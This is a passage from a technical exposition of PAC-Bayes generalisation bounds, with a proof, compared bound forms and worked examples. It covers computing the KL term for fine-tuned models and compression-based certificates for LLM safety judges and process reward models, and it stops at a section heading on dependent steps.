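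The classifiers can vote, weighted by Q. Morvant, Koço and Ralaivola (2018), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Confusion Matrix for Multi-Class Classification*, recall the standard argument that when the vote is wrong, at least half of the classifiers (by weight) are wrong, so the vote errs at most twice as often as the Gibbs classifier. A bound of 13.5% on R(Q) therefore becomes 27% for the vote. The factor of two is usually pessimistic, since voting tends to reduce error. Averaging the classifiers' scores instead of their votes avoids the factor if the loss is convex in the score, as the absolute difference between score and label is.

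One can also draw a single classifier from Q and use it for every prediction. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* proves a bound for this case that replaces the KL divergence with ln(Q(h)/P(h)), evaluated at the drawn classifier. The failure probability δ then covers the random draw of the classifier as well as that of the sample. If the class is finite or countable, Q can instead put all its weight on the deployed model. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, do this for language models that judge whether a response is safe, because a safety system normally runs one fixed judge. With a continuous prior such as a Gaussian, the KL divergence would be infinite because any single model has prior probability zero.

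### Nobody has to believe the prior

The terms "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian inference, where they have stricter meanings. A Bayesian prior expresses what somebody believes before seeing the data, and the posterior follows from it by Bayes' rule, so anyone who rejects the prior has reason to reject the conclusion.

In a PAC-Bayes bound, the prior P is a reference point and can be any distribution chosen without looking at the sample. A poor prior makes the KL divergence large and the bound loose, but the bound still holds. The posterior Q can also be any distribution and need not come from Bayes' rule. For example, running gradient descent and adding noise to the final weights gives a valid posterior.

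The *Gibbs posterior* reweights each classifier's prior probability by exp(−λR̂(h)), where λ > 0 sets the weight on training error. It minimises R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ over all Q. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, as cross-entropy is, and λ = n, the Gibbs posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

An extreme prior shows how the KL term accounts for memorisation. Let P label every possible step by an independent fair coin toss, and let Q be the Bayesian posterior, which is P conditioned on matching all 10,000 training labels. Q has zero training error but has learned nothing about any other step, so its test error is 50%. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* uses a uniform prior of this kind to show that inference cannot begin without a bias towards some functions. The prior probability of matching all the training labels is 2^−10,000, so the KL divergence is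 10,000 ln 2, about 6,931. With δ = 0.05, the sharpest of the bounds below then limits the test error to 50.04%, just above its true value.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* also points out that a preference over hypotheses protects against overfitting only if it suits the problem. The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for every prior, but it is useful only if the prior gives reasonable weight to good classifiers, and the mathematics does not supply such a prior.

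### The proof

The proof uses the binary KL divergence, which compares two error rates q and p as if they were the biases of two coins:

kl(q|p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

It begins with an inequality that involves no sample. For any bounded function φ on classifiers and any distribution Q,

E_{h∼Q} φ(h) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_{h∼P} exp(φ(h)).

This is the *change of measure*, due in its general form to Donsker and Varadhan. To derive it, let P_φ be the distribution that multiplies each classifier's prior probability by exp(φ(h)) and then rescales so that the total is 1. Writing out the definition gives

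KL(Q‖P_φ) = KL(Q‖P) − E_{h∼Q} φ(h) + ln E_{h∼P} exp(φ(h)),

and since the left-hand side cannot be negative, the inequality follows. It turns an average over Q, which training chose, into an average over P, which training had no influence on.

Now let φ(h) = n kl(R̂(h)|R(h)), a measure of how misleading the training error of h is. For one fixed classifier with test error p and 0–1 loss, the number k of wrong verdicts on n independent steps follows the binomial distribution. The probability of k wrong verdicts contains the factor p^k(1 − p)^(n−k), and exp(φ(h)) contains the same factor in its denominator. They cancel, and what remains is

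E_S exp( n kl(R̂(h)|R(h)) ) = Σ_k C(n,k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k),

where E_S averages over samples, C(n,k) is the binomial coefficient and k runs from 0 to n. This sum does not depend on h at all. Morvant and colleagues state the theorem with the exact sum, which is about 126 for n = 10,000. Maurer showed in 2004 that 2√n, here 200, is an upper limit, and that the limit also holds for losses anywhere between 0 and 1. The difference between 126 and 200 is worth less than half a unit of KL. This is the only step that needs the examples to be independent of one another.

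The limit holds for each fixed h, so it also holds on average over the prior:

E_S E_{h∼P} exp( n kl(R̂(h)|R(h)) ) = E_{h∼P} E_S exp( n kl(R̂(h)|R(h)) ) ≤ 2√n.  (∗)

**The proof uses the prior's independence from the sample at the equals sign in (∗).** Swapping the two averages is valid only if P is the same for every sample. Otherwise, h on the left is drawn from a distribution that depends on the sample, and a bound for fixed classifiers does not apply to it. Without this requirement, a developer could centre P on the trained model and set Q = P, which would make the KL term zero and produce a false certificate. This is the same mistake as applying Hoeffding's inequality to the training error.

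Call the inner average on the left of (∗) X(S). It is a positive number that depends on the sample and the prior, and its mean is at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, X(S) exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. On every other sample, the change of measure gives

n E_{h∼Q} kl(R̂(h)|R(h)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)

for any Q whatever. The function kl is convex in its two arguments together, so by Jensen's inequality its value at the average errors is no larger than its average value. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

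kl( R̂(Q)|R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n  for every Q at once.

The result holds for every Q simultaneously because the only random quantity in the proof is X(S), which does not depend on Q. Once X(S) is bounded, the remaining steps are deterministic inequalities. A developer can therefore train a hundred posteriors on the same steps, compute the bound for each and report the lowest, without correcting for the selection. But trying a hundred priors requires dividing δ among them.

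### Three forms of the bound

The theorem just proved is the **Seeger–Langford form**, with Maurer's constant. It bounds R(Q) indirectly, by the largest p for which kl(R̂(Q)|p) is at most the right-hand side. No formula gives this p in general, but a few lines of code can find it by bisection.

In the running example, suppose the posterior has an average training error of 10% and a KL divergence of 50 from the prior. Restricting the prior to a region containing about 2 × 10^−22 of its probability would give the same divergence. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(2√n/δ) is ln 4,000, or about 8.3, and the right-hand side is 58.3/10,000 = 0.00583. Solving for p gives p ≈ 0.135, so the upper bound on the error is 13.5%.

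The **square-root form** follows from Pinsker's inequality, kl(q|p) ≥ 2(q − p)²:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

Many papers quote only this version. For example, *Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from it to build an algorithm that learns from a stream of tasks. This version gives an allowance of √(58.3/20,000) = 0.054 and a ceiling of 15.4%. An early version by McAllester, with larger constants under the root, would give a ceiling of 16.5%.

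Since it comes from the binary-KL form by a further inequality, the square-root form is never the tighter of the two. Pinsker's inequality treats every error rate as though it fluctuated as much as a rate of 50% does. An observed rate near 10% fluctuates by about 0.3/√n, compared with 0.5/√n for one near 50%, and a rate near zero hardly fluctuates at all. Tolstikhin and Seldin's approximation makes the effect visible. With b for the right-hand side of the theorem, it is

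R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( 2R̂(Q) b ) + 2b.

This gives 14.6% in the running example. When the training error is zero, as for a fine-tuned network that fits its training steps perfectly, the middle term vanishes and the rest shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. The exact binary-KL ceiling is then 1 − e^(−b), about 0.006, while the square-root form gives 0.054, about nine times as much. At a training error of 50%, the two ceilings differ by less than 0.0002.

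**Catoni's form** has a free parameter C > 0:

R(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −C R̂(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ] / ( 1 − e^(−C) ).

The proof is the same, except that now φ(h) = n[−ln(1 − R(h)(1 − e^(−C))) − C R̂(h)]. For 0–1 loss, the binomial average of exp(φ(h)) is exactly 1, so the term ln(2√n) disappears, but the developer has to fix C before seeing the sample. The table shows how much fixing C in advance can loosen the bound when the KL divergence is 50.

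| Form | Ceiling at 10% training error | Ceiling at zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root | 15.4% | 5.4% |
| Binary KL | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| Catoni, C = 0.1 | 16.0% | 5.6% |
| Catoni, C = 0.33 | 13.4% | 1.9% |
| Catoni, C = 1 | 15.8% | 0.8% |

For a training error of 10%, C = 0.33 is close to the best value and gives a ceiling about 0.1 percentage points lower than the binary-KL form. A value three times too large or too small gives a higher ceiling than the square-root form. To reduce the risk of a poor choice, the developer can list several values of C in advance and divide δ among them. With n = 10,000 steps, a list of 200 values adds ln 200 to the numerator, which exactly cancels the ln(2√n) saved by using Catoni's form.

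Lamb and colleagues use a later version that holds for all values of the parameter simultaneously, with 2 + √(2n) in place of 2√n. They note that minimising this bound over the parameter gives the same value as solving the binary-KL inequality. Germain, Lacasse, Laviolette and Marchand showed that any convex function can in principle replace kl in the proof if its exponential moment can be bounded. According to *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, none of these functions seems to beat the binary-KL form on average by more than the ln(2√n) term.

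The binary-KL form is therefore the natural default for a final certificate. The square-root form is convenient for rough calculation. Catoni's form is easier to minimise during training because, for a fixed C, the Gibbs posterior with λ = Cn minimises it exactly.

### How large the KL divergence can be

In the running example, the square-root form reaches 1 and becomes vacuous when the term under the root is 0.9² = 0.81, which means a KL divergence of 16,200 less the 8.3 for confidence. The binary-KL form never quite reaches 1, but at that divergence it gives 88%, which is too high to be useful. Both forms pass 50%, the error of a coin toss, much earlier, at a divergence of about 3,190 for the square-root form and 3,670 for the binary-KL form. A divergence of 1,000 still gives 32.5% and 28.3% respectively.

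These limits grow almost in proportion to the number of steps, so the relevant quantity is the divergence per labelled step. A divergence of 16,200 nats is about 23,400 bits, or 2.9 kilobytes. With a uniform prior over all settings of seven billion 16-bit weights and a posterior on a single setting, the divergence is 78 billion nats. A useful certificate for a fine-tuned reward model therefore needs a far better prior, a posterior that leaves most of the weights nearly undetermined, or both.

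The theorem also gives a lower bound on the KL divergence in the experiments where networks fitted random labels. When the labels are coin tosses, every posterior has a test error of 50%. If Q nevertheless has zero training error, then ln 2 is at most (KL + 8.3)/10,000, so the KL divergence must be at least 6,923, except on the 5% of samples where the theorem may fail. The memorising posterior described earlier has a divergence of 6,931, about 8 above this minimum. No such minimum applies when the labels are real and the classifier does well on new steps. A PAC-Bayes bound can therefore distinguish the two cases, which a complexity term for the whole class cannot do. Whether it does so for an actual network depends on the KL divergence that researchers can compute.

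### A learnable problem with no good prior

There are easy learning problems on which every PAC-Bayes bound of this kind fails. Livni and Moran (2020) proved this in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* for thresholds on a line, one of the simplest hypothesis classes.

Suppose a fixed checker gives each step a whole-number score from 1 to N, and the correct steps are exactly those that score above an unknown cut-off. A learner can choose any cut-off that agrees with the sample. Fewer than 50 labelled steps are enough for a test error below 25% with 99% confidence, however large N is.

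The appendix to Catoni's monograph, *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), gives an example of this type that compares measurements between 0 and 1 with thresholds under a uniform prior. With a single measurement (a score) and a known direction, a natural posterior is uniform over the thresholds that agree with the sample, which fill the gap between the highest rejected score and the lowest accepted one. Its KL divergence from the prior is ln(1/gap). If 10,000 scores are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the gap is about 1/10,000 and the divergence is about 9. But if the scores cluster around the true threshold, the gap can be arbitrarily small and the divergence arbitrarily large. A prior concentrated on the cluster would fix this particular case, but choosing that prior requires knowing where the cluster is.

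Livni and Moran's theorem applies even when the prior P is chosen with knowledge of the data distribution. For any algorithm that turns m examples into a posterior Q, and any number B, there is a distribution of scores with noise-free labels on which every prior gives the same result: with probability at least 1/16 over the sample, either KL(Q‖P) exceeds B or the posterior's test error exceeds 25%. This distribution may depend on the algorithm but not on the prior.

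The proof sketch uses an algorithm that spreads its posterior over the cut-offs at the m sample points, with more weight on those with lower training error. As a new step's score rises past the best of these cut-offs, the probability of accepting the step jumps by at least 1/m. If that sample point moves along the interval between its neighbours while the other examples stay fixed, the jump moves with it, so each position yields a different posterior. No single prior can be close to all of these posteriors. If I is the number of positions, then for at least a quarter of them the divergence is at least of order (1/m²) ln I, up to a smaller logarithmic factor. This lower bound grows without limit as N does.

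An arbitrary algorithm may not behave this regularly, so Livni and Moran use Ramsey theory, the branch of combinatorics concerned with orderly patterns that must appear in any sufficiently large structure. It guarantees a set of scores on which the algorithm behaves almost as regularly as the one above, but that set is extremely small compared with N.

They conclude that any algorithm with a good PAC-Bayes bound must do badly on some distribution where nearest-neighbour classification does well. Nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new point the label of the closest training point, learns thresholds quickly on every distribution. They also take the result as evidence that an algorithm's bias towards some prior does not explain generalisation in every case.

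According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), reviewers objected that the paper considers a PAC-Bayes bound that is far from the tightest. The reply was that even Seeger's bound can fail. This is right because all three forms above contain KL(Q‖P)/n, so none of them helps if the divergence is unlimited. The theorem does not directly cover bounds that measure the distance from prior to posterior differently.

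Livni and Moran raise a more serious reservation, which they call perhaps the biggest caveat to their result. Their theorem requires the number of examples to grow with N, but only like the iterated logarithm, log* N, which is the number of times one must take the logarithm before the result falls to 1 or below. In base 2, log* of 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits, is 5. The theorem leaves open whether some algorithm gets a good PAC-Bayes bound from a number of examples that grows this slowly, and such a number would be nearly constant for any N that could occur in practice.

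They also show that the difficulty disappears if the algorithm knows how the scores are distributed, even without their labels. It can then list about 1/ε cut-offs in advance, so that every possible cut-off has an error rate within ε/2 of one on the list. With a uniform prior over the list, the divergence is about ln(1/ε) for every N. Setting some labelled steps aside also avoids the problem. If a developer uses 50 steps to choose the cut-off and puts both prior and posterior on it, the KL divergence in the bound on the remaining steps is zero.

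For a step-level reward model, the limitation matters mainly as a warning not to expect PAC-Bayes to explain everything that can be learned. Certificates that have been computed remain valid. The limitation also doesn't affect a real cut-off, since a score stored in 64 bits allows at most 2^64 cut-offs. With a uniform prior over those, the KL term is at most 64 ln 2, about 44, which is less than the 50 in the running example.

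## Computing the KL term for a trained model

Fine-tuning produces a single weight vector w, but the PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the average error of classifiers drawn from a distribution Q. To compute a certificate, a developer must choose a Q that represents the trained model and a prior P that is close to Q but does not depend on the sample.

### One model under a continuous prior

The obvious choice for Q is a point mass, which puts all its probability on w. Under a continuous prior, as already mentioned, the KL divergence is then infinite. To see how it grows, let Q be uniform over a small cube of side s around w, and let the prior have density p. With d weights, the prior probability of the cube is about p(w)s^d, so

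KL(Q‖P) ≈ −ln p(w) + d ln(1/s).

Halving s adds d ln 2 to the KL divergence, or about 4.9 billion for a model with seven billion weights. As s goes to zero, the distribution approaches a point mass and the divergence goes to infinity.

This matters for the one PAC-Bayes theorem stated specifically for process reward models. Song and colleagues prove the square-root form with slightly different constants, ln(n/δ) over 2(n − 1) in place of ln(2√n/δ) over 2n. In the running example, with a KL divergence of 50, their version gives a ceiling of 15.6% instead of 15.4%. They then observe that developers normally fix a reward model after training, take Q to be a point mass on the trained parameters φ̂, and arrive at a "pointwise guarantee":

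R(φ̂) − R̂(φ̂) ≤ √( (ln(1/P(φ̂)) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ).

The step is valid if P gives φ̂ positive probability. But the theorem also allows continuous priors, for which the right-hand side is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

Replacing the probability with the prior's density doesn't help, although Song and colleagues call P(φ̂) a density when they discuss how to estimate it. Suppose the prior is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01 for each weight. Its density at the centre is about 40 per weight, so for a model with 1.5 billion weights, ln(1/density) is about −5.5 billion, which makes the quantity under the formula's square root negative.

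A discrete prior makes the pointwise formula correct, and such a prior always exists because computers store weights with finite precision. The formula's usefulness depends on how much probability the prior gives to the model that training returns.

### Gaussian noise around the weights

The other repair keeps the continuous prior and spreads out the posterior. Let P be a Gaussian centred on the weights w₀ from which fine-tuning starts, with standard deviation σ in every direction, and let Q be the same Gaussian centred on w. A classifier drawn from Q has weights w + σξ, where ξ is standard Gaussian noise, and the log ratio of the two densities at that point is

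‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²) + ξ·(w − w₀)/σ.

The second term averages to zero, so KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²).

The number of weights drops out of the KL term only because P and Q have the same standard deviation. If Q had half the standard deviation of P, each weight would add another 0.32 to the term, or 2.2 billion in total for seven billion weights.

More noise lowers the divergence and raises the training error. One can calculate both effects for a linear head on a frozen language model. The head from the Rademacher calculation has feature vectors of length at most 1 and a weight vector of length 10. If training starts from zero, the divergence is 50/σ². The noise changes the score of a step by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation at most σ, so a correct verdict with margin m flips with probability at most Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. As before,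 the head gets 10% of the 10,000 training steps wrong, 5% right with a margin below 1, 7% right with a margin between 1 and 4, and 78% right with a larger margin. The ceilings in the table come from the binary-KL form with δ = 0.05.

| Noise σ | KL divergence | Average training error, at most | Ceiling on test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 12.7% | 20.4% |
| 1 | 50 | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| 2 | 12.5 | 16.4% | 18.9% |
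| 4 | 3.1 | 27.7% | 29.9% |

Since σ is part of the prior, trying four values of σ adds ln 4 to the numerator, but the best upper bound still rounds to 17.6%.

The Rademacher bounds for the same head were 28.2% and 36.2%. They apply to the trained head, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound of 17.6% applies to a head with fresh noise at every step, which nobody would deploy. Because the noise is symmetric, a majority vote over the noisy heads always agrees with the trained head, so the factor-of-two argument gives a bound of about 35% for the trained head. Most of the improvement therefore does not apply to the trained head.

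The divergence is much larger for a whole network. Suppose fine-tuning moves seven billion weights by a total distance of 2. A divergence of 50 then requires σ = 0.2, but the weights of large language models are mostly a few hundredths in size, so noise at that level would swamp them. At σ = 0.001 the divergence is two million, and the developer would need 400 million labelled steps to match the divergence per step in the running example.

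Developers can get a tighter bound by giving each weight its own noise level, with more noise where the network tolerates it, and training the noise levels to minimise the bound. PAC-Bayes became known in deep learning for its results on stochastic networks. Lamb and colleagues cite Dziugaite and Roy (2017) for non-vacuous bounds on deep networks. The networks in that work had random weights and many more parameters than training examples.

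### A prior learned from part of the data

The prior has to be independent only of the steps used to compute the bound. A developer can therefore train on one part of the sample, centre the prior on the result, and compute the bound on the rest. The developer can still train the final model on the whole sample, as long as the training error in the bound comes only from steps that were not used to build the prior.

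Suppose the developer trains the linear head on half of the 10,000 steps and centres the prior on the result. If further training on all 10,000 steps moves the head by a distance of only 2, compared with 10 from zero, the divergence with σ = 1 falls from 50 to 2. If the average error on the other 5,000 steps is again 13.6%, the bound is 15.9%. This is lower than the 17.6% obtained with the prior centred at zero, even though the new bound uses half as many steps.

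If the developer skips the further training and deploys the first head, both P and Q can be a point mass on that head. The divergence is then zero, and the theorem reduces to an ordinary held-out test. If the head's error is 10% on the 5,000 untouched steps, Hoeffding's inequality gives a ceiling of 11.7% for that single head, without noise. This method is much simpler than using a learned prior and divides the data the same way, so it is the baseline against which a learned prior should be judged.

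*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) tried learned priors on a different kind of classifier, a language model with fixed weights and an adjustable prompt. Following earlier work by Akinwande and colleagues, it used a language model as the prior over prompts. If the prior gives a prompt probability P(prompt), the KL divergence from the prior to a point mass on that prompt is −ln P(prompt), which is finite because prompts are discrete. For a uniform posterior over k prompts, the divergence is the average of −ln P(prompt) over those prompts, minus ln k. The experiments used k = 1.

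Madras and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify hate speech and searched automatically for the prompt that minimised the bound, which held at 90% confidence. The best result came from a prior conditioned on a short handwritten description of the task. Under this prior, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a divergence of 17.4. With this prompt, the classifier got 13.1% of 160 training examples and 11.2% of the test examples wrong, and the reported bound on the error rate was 46.8%. The printed formula gives 61% for these numbers, and the reported figure matches a version in which the last term is not doubled. The reported bound still holds, because the binary-KL form gives a lower bound value of 37%.

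A prior fitted to successful prompts from an earlier search gave a looser bound of 69.5%, or 58.7% after adjustment to 160 examples, although the prompt chosen with it had a slightly lower test error of 10.4%. A bound that uses a fitted prior is valid only if the earlier search used different examples. When the search minimised training error alone, it found a much longer prompt with a training error of 8.7%, a divergence of 83.3 and an adjusted bound of 95.3%. Its test error was 14.1%, so the bound's penalty on the longer prompt was justified here. All these results come from one small dataset.

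For a step-level judge with 10,000 labelled steps, such a prior would lower the error ceiling. A prompt with a divergence of 40 and a training error of 10% would have a ceiling of 13.2%, compared with about 21% from counting all prompts of up to 20 tokens.

### A prior based on description length

A language model that assigns probabilities to prompts is one example of a more general construction, in which the prior comes from a code. Suppose every classifier in a finite or countable class has a binary codeword, and no codeword is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−b) over all codewords, where b is the length in bits, is at most 1. The developer can therefore use a prior that gives each classifier a probability of at least 2^(−b). For a point mass on a classifier with a codeword of b bits,

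KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)) ≤ b ln 2.

Each bit of the model's description adds at most 0.69 to the divergence, so the divergence of 50 in the running example corresponds to a 72-bit (nine-byte) description. The certificate then applies to the deployed model itself, without noise or a factor of two.

The sparsity formula of Song and colleagues has the form that such a code produces. To describe a model in which most weights are zero, one can list the positions and values of the others. Each position among d weights takes log₂ d bits, or ln d nats. Their bound is

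√( (c‖φ̂‖₀ ln d + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ),

where ‖φ̂‖₀ is the number of nonzero weights and c is an unspecified constant. If each value takes 16 bits, c is about 1.5 for a model of 1.5 billion weights.

Skywork-PRM-1.5B, one of the reward models in the experiments, has about 1.5 billion weights. A fine-tuned language model is normally dense, so practically none of its weights is exactly zero. With c = 1, δ = 0.05 and n = 800,000, the number of labels in PRM800K, the formula gives about 140 for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. For the result to fall below 1, at most about 76,000 weights could be nonzero. For it to fall to 0.1, at most about 760 could be.

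Song and colleagues use sparsity as a proxy for generalisation error and feed it to the controller that allocates computing during a search. The proxy only has to rank reward models correctly, so it need not be a tight bound. But among dense models trained on equally large samples, this formula ranks the smaller model first, regardless of how either was trained. They offer empirical support for the proxy, which is necessary because the theorem doesn't justify it for dense models.

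For a fine-tuned model, the formula should count only the bits needed to encode the change made by fine-tuning. The original weights w₀ were fixed before anyone drew the sample, so they can be part of the decoder, the procedure that turns a codeword back into a classifier, and add nothing to the code length.

### Certificates for safety judges

Lamb and colleagues built their certificates on this principle. They adapted five existing safety judges (guardrail models) to each of four benchmarks. The judges were Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. The Egida, Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails benchmarks include complete responses, while OpenAI Moderation contains only prompts. None of them labels individual reasoning steps.

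The main difficulty was encoding the weight changes from fine-tuning in few enough bits. The standard method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes each weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices B and A, so that the new matrix is W₀ + BA. For the smallest Llama Guard at rank 4, encoding B and A takes nearly two million bits, even after rounding each number to 2 bits and compressing the file. LoRA-XS trains only a small square matrix between fixed factors of W₀ and takes about 2,600 bits at rank 2. TinyLoRA builds that small matrix from fixed random matrices, scaled by as few as one trainable number. In its tied variant, all the matrices within a layer share the same trainable numbers.

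Llama Guard 3 8B has 32 layers, so an adaptation with one number per layer consists of 32 numbers. At 2 bits each, they take 64 bits. The decoder also needs a scale to turn the rounded values back into weights. One 16-bit scale per layer adds 512 bits, for a total of 576. LoRA-GT, the variant introduced by Lamb and colleagues, uses a single scale for all layers and needs 64 + 16 = 80 bits.

The decoder must also know where the file ends, so each file starts with its length, written in the Elias delta code, a standard code for whole numbers. This brings the 80-bit file to 91 bits and its divergence to 63. For the 576-bit file, the divergence is 410. With 792 training examples, as on Egida, and a training error of 15%, the upper bounds on the true error are about 34% and 65%, so the scales alone can determine whether the bound is informative.

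The real descriptions also contain a random seed and a few bits that record which configuration the developer chose. Recording a choice among K configurations takes log₂ K bits, rounded up, so a search over a thousand adds only 10 bits. The developer uses the same examples to train the model, choose the configuration and compute the certificate.

Rounding creates the same trade-off between simplicity and accuracy as Gaussian noise. Across 60 LoRA-GT adapters, rounding to 2 bits raised the average training loss by 0.065, compared with 0.004 for 4 bits. The 2-bit versions still had lower certificates on average on the two small benchmarks, because each bit adds more to the bound when the sample is small. On the two large benchmarks, 4 bits worked better.

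For 0–1 loss and δ = 0.05, the LoRA-GT certificates and measured test errors of the five models were as follows.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Certificates | Measured test errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% |

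On BeaverTails, every certificate is within two percentage points of the test error. On Egida, the certificates are roughly twice the test error but well below 50%. Lamb and colleagues also certified the Brier loss, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. Those certificates ranged from about 0.32 on Egida to 0.14 on BeaverTails. A bound on the Brier loss would be relevant to step-level reward models, whose users often rely on the score as well as the verdict.

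LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of model, benchmark and loss, and ordinary LoRA's certificate was vacuous in all of them. Model size affected the certificates less than the length of the adaptation did. The choice of inequality had a smaller effect, with a square-root bound looser than the paper's bound by about 0.015 on average.

The compact adapters used for the certificates make more errors. On BeaverTails, LoRA-GT's test error was 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than LoRA's. On Egida, the smallest Qwen3Guard had a test error of 16.8% with LoRA-GT and 8.7% with LoRA. Most of the difference was there before rounding, so it comes mainly from the small number of trainable values.

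The certificate also requires that the original guardrail model was not trained on the certification sample, because that model is part of the prior. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware of any such overlap. Developers of step-level reward models would have to consider the same risk with public datasets such as PRM800K, which a recent language model may well have been pre-trained on.

### A certificate for the model that writes the solutions

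*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies the same idea to a policy, the language model that produces answers. It gives a lower bound on the policy's accuracy on new problems. The policy is trained with rewards that software can check, such as whether a final answer is correct or a program passes its tests.

A policy samples its answers at random, so its accuracy depends on both the sampled tokens and the sampled problems. Zhu and colleagues separate the two with the Gumbel-max trick. They add independent random noise from a fixed distribution to the model's score for each token and pick the token with the highest total. This gives the same distribution over tokens as sampling from the model's probabilities, but it makes the answer a deterministic function of the problem, the noise and the weights, so the usual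 argument for a coded classifier applies. The same trick would also suit generative reward models, which sample a critique before they score a step.

Since the bound allows any training method, a large LoRA adapter was first trained by reinforcement learning, then a TinyLoRA student was trained to imitate it, and finally the student's parameters were rounded to five levels. The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, and each of the four domains (mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries) had between 439,000 and 2.5 million training examples. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's and within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. Without the teacher, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average.

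A developer could train a step-level reward model in the same way, using a large model to find a good classifier and a small adapter to reproduce it. The certificate would then cover only the adapter.

### Comparison with held-out labels

Neither of these certificates was computed for a step-level reward model. Song and colleagues prove a theorem for such models but do not evaluate it numerically in the body of their paper. The results for safety judges give some idea of what to expect. If an 80-bit adapter reached a training error of 10% on the 10,000 steps of the running example, the upper bound on its error would be about 14%. It is uncertain whether 80 bits would be enough to reach that training error. Guardrail models could already judge safety before they were adapted, whereas a general language model has not necessarily learned to grade reasoning steps. Adapting an existing step-level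 reward model to new data would be closer to the safety-judge case.

The alternative is to hold out some labelled steps. Lamb and colleagues tested this by setting aside between 0.1% and 50% of their training data. They used a sharper relative of Hoeffding's inequality, in which the binary KL divergence between observed and true error is at most ln(1/δ)/n′ for n′ held-out examples. With very small held-out sets, the PAC-Bayes certificates were tighter, by up to 0.27 on Egida and 0.24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bounds became tighter when about 10% of the data was held out on Egida (roughly 80 examples) and OpenAI Moderation (130), and about 1% on Aegis (290). On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within 0.03 of each other.

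In the running example, the right-hand side of the binary-KL certificate is (KL + 8)/n, and that of the held-out bound is 3/n′. If the observed error rates are equal, the two ceilings are equal when n′/n = 3/(KL + 8). This fraction is about 4% for the 80-bit adapter, so about 420 held-out steps would give the same ceiling as the certificate computed on all 10,000 steps.

A second comparison, shown here for Qwen3Guard 8B, uses the benchmarks' own test splits. The last two columns add Hoeffding's allowance to the measured test error. For ordinary LoRA, the allowance includes a correction for choosing the best of six configurations on the test split.

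| Benchmark | Test examples | LoRA-GT, certificate | LoRA-GT, held-out ceiling | LoRA, held-out ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 196 | 36.0% | 24.5% | 20.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 336 | 26.5% | 21.0% | 19.1% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 1,925 | 17.8% | 17.9% | 14.7% |
| BeaverTails | 33,396 | 16.9% | 16.9% | 14.9% |

For the same judge, the held-out ceiling is much lower than the PAC-Bayes ceiling on the small benchmarks and practically equal to it on the large ones. Held-out labels can also certify the more accurate LoRA judge, for which the PAC-Bayes certificate is vacuous, and this gives the lowest ceiling on every benchmark. The comparison somewhat favours the held-out method, which uses labels that the PAC-Bayes certificate does not. But adding Egida's 196 test examples to the training sample would reduce the complexity term per example by only a fifth.

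Lamb and colleagues prefer their certificates because labelled safety data can be scarce and holding some out leaves less for training. Both points are true, but the certificates are also loosest when labels are scarce.

Their other reason is that a held-out bound doesn't help explain why a model generalises. It depends only on the observed error and the number of examples, so it is the same for a thousand-bit adapter and a million-bit one that make equally many mistakes. A compression certificate also shows that a model with a short description and a low training error must have a low test error, except on a small share of samples. But models with longer descriptions don't necessarily generalise worse. In all 40 combinations, the LoRA adapters had much longer descriptions than the LoRA-GT adapters and lower test losses. Description length is closely associated with the tightness of the certificates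 partly because it is a term in the bound.

A more practical advantage of the PAC-Bayes certificate is that it remains valid however the developer searched for a model. Developers often design each new version of a reward model in response to the last one's results on the same held-out steps. The correction for a list of candidates does not cover this repeated use, because no list exists in advance.

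## Dependent steps, wrong labels and other conditions on the training sample

The certificates in the previous sections depend on conditions that ordinary reward-model data do not meet. Steps from the same solution are not independent, some labels are wrong, the base model's pretraining data may include the training problems, and the training loss has no upper bound. Most of these failures can be repaired, and the running example shows how much each repair weakens the certificate.

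### Steps from the same solution

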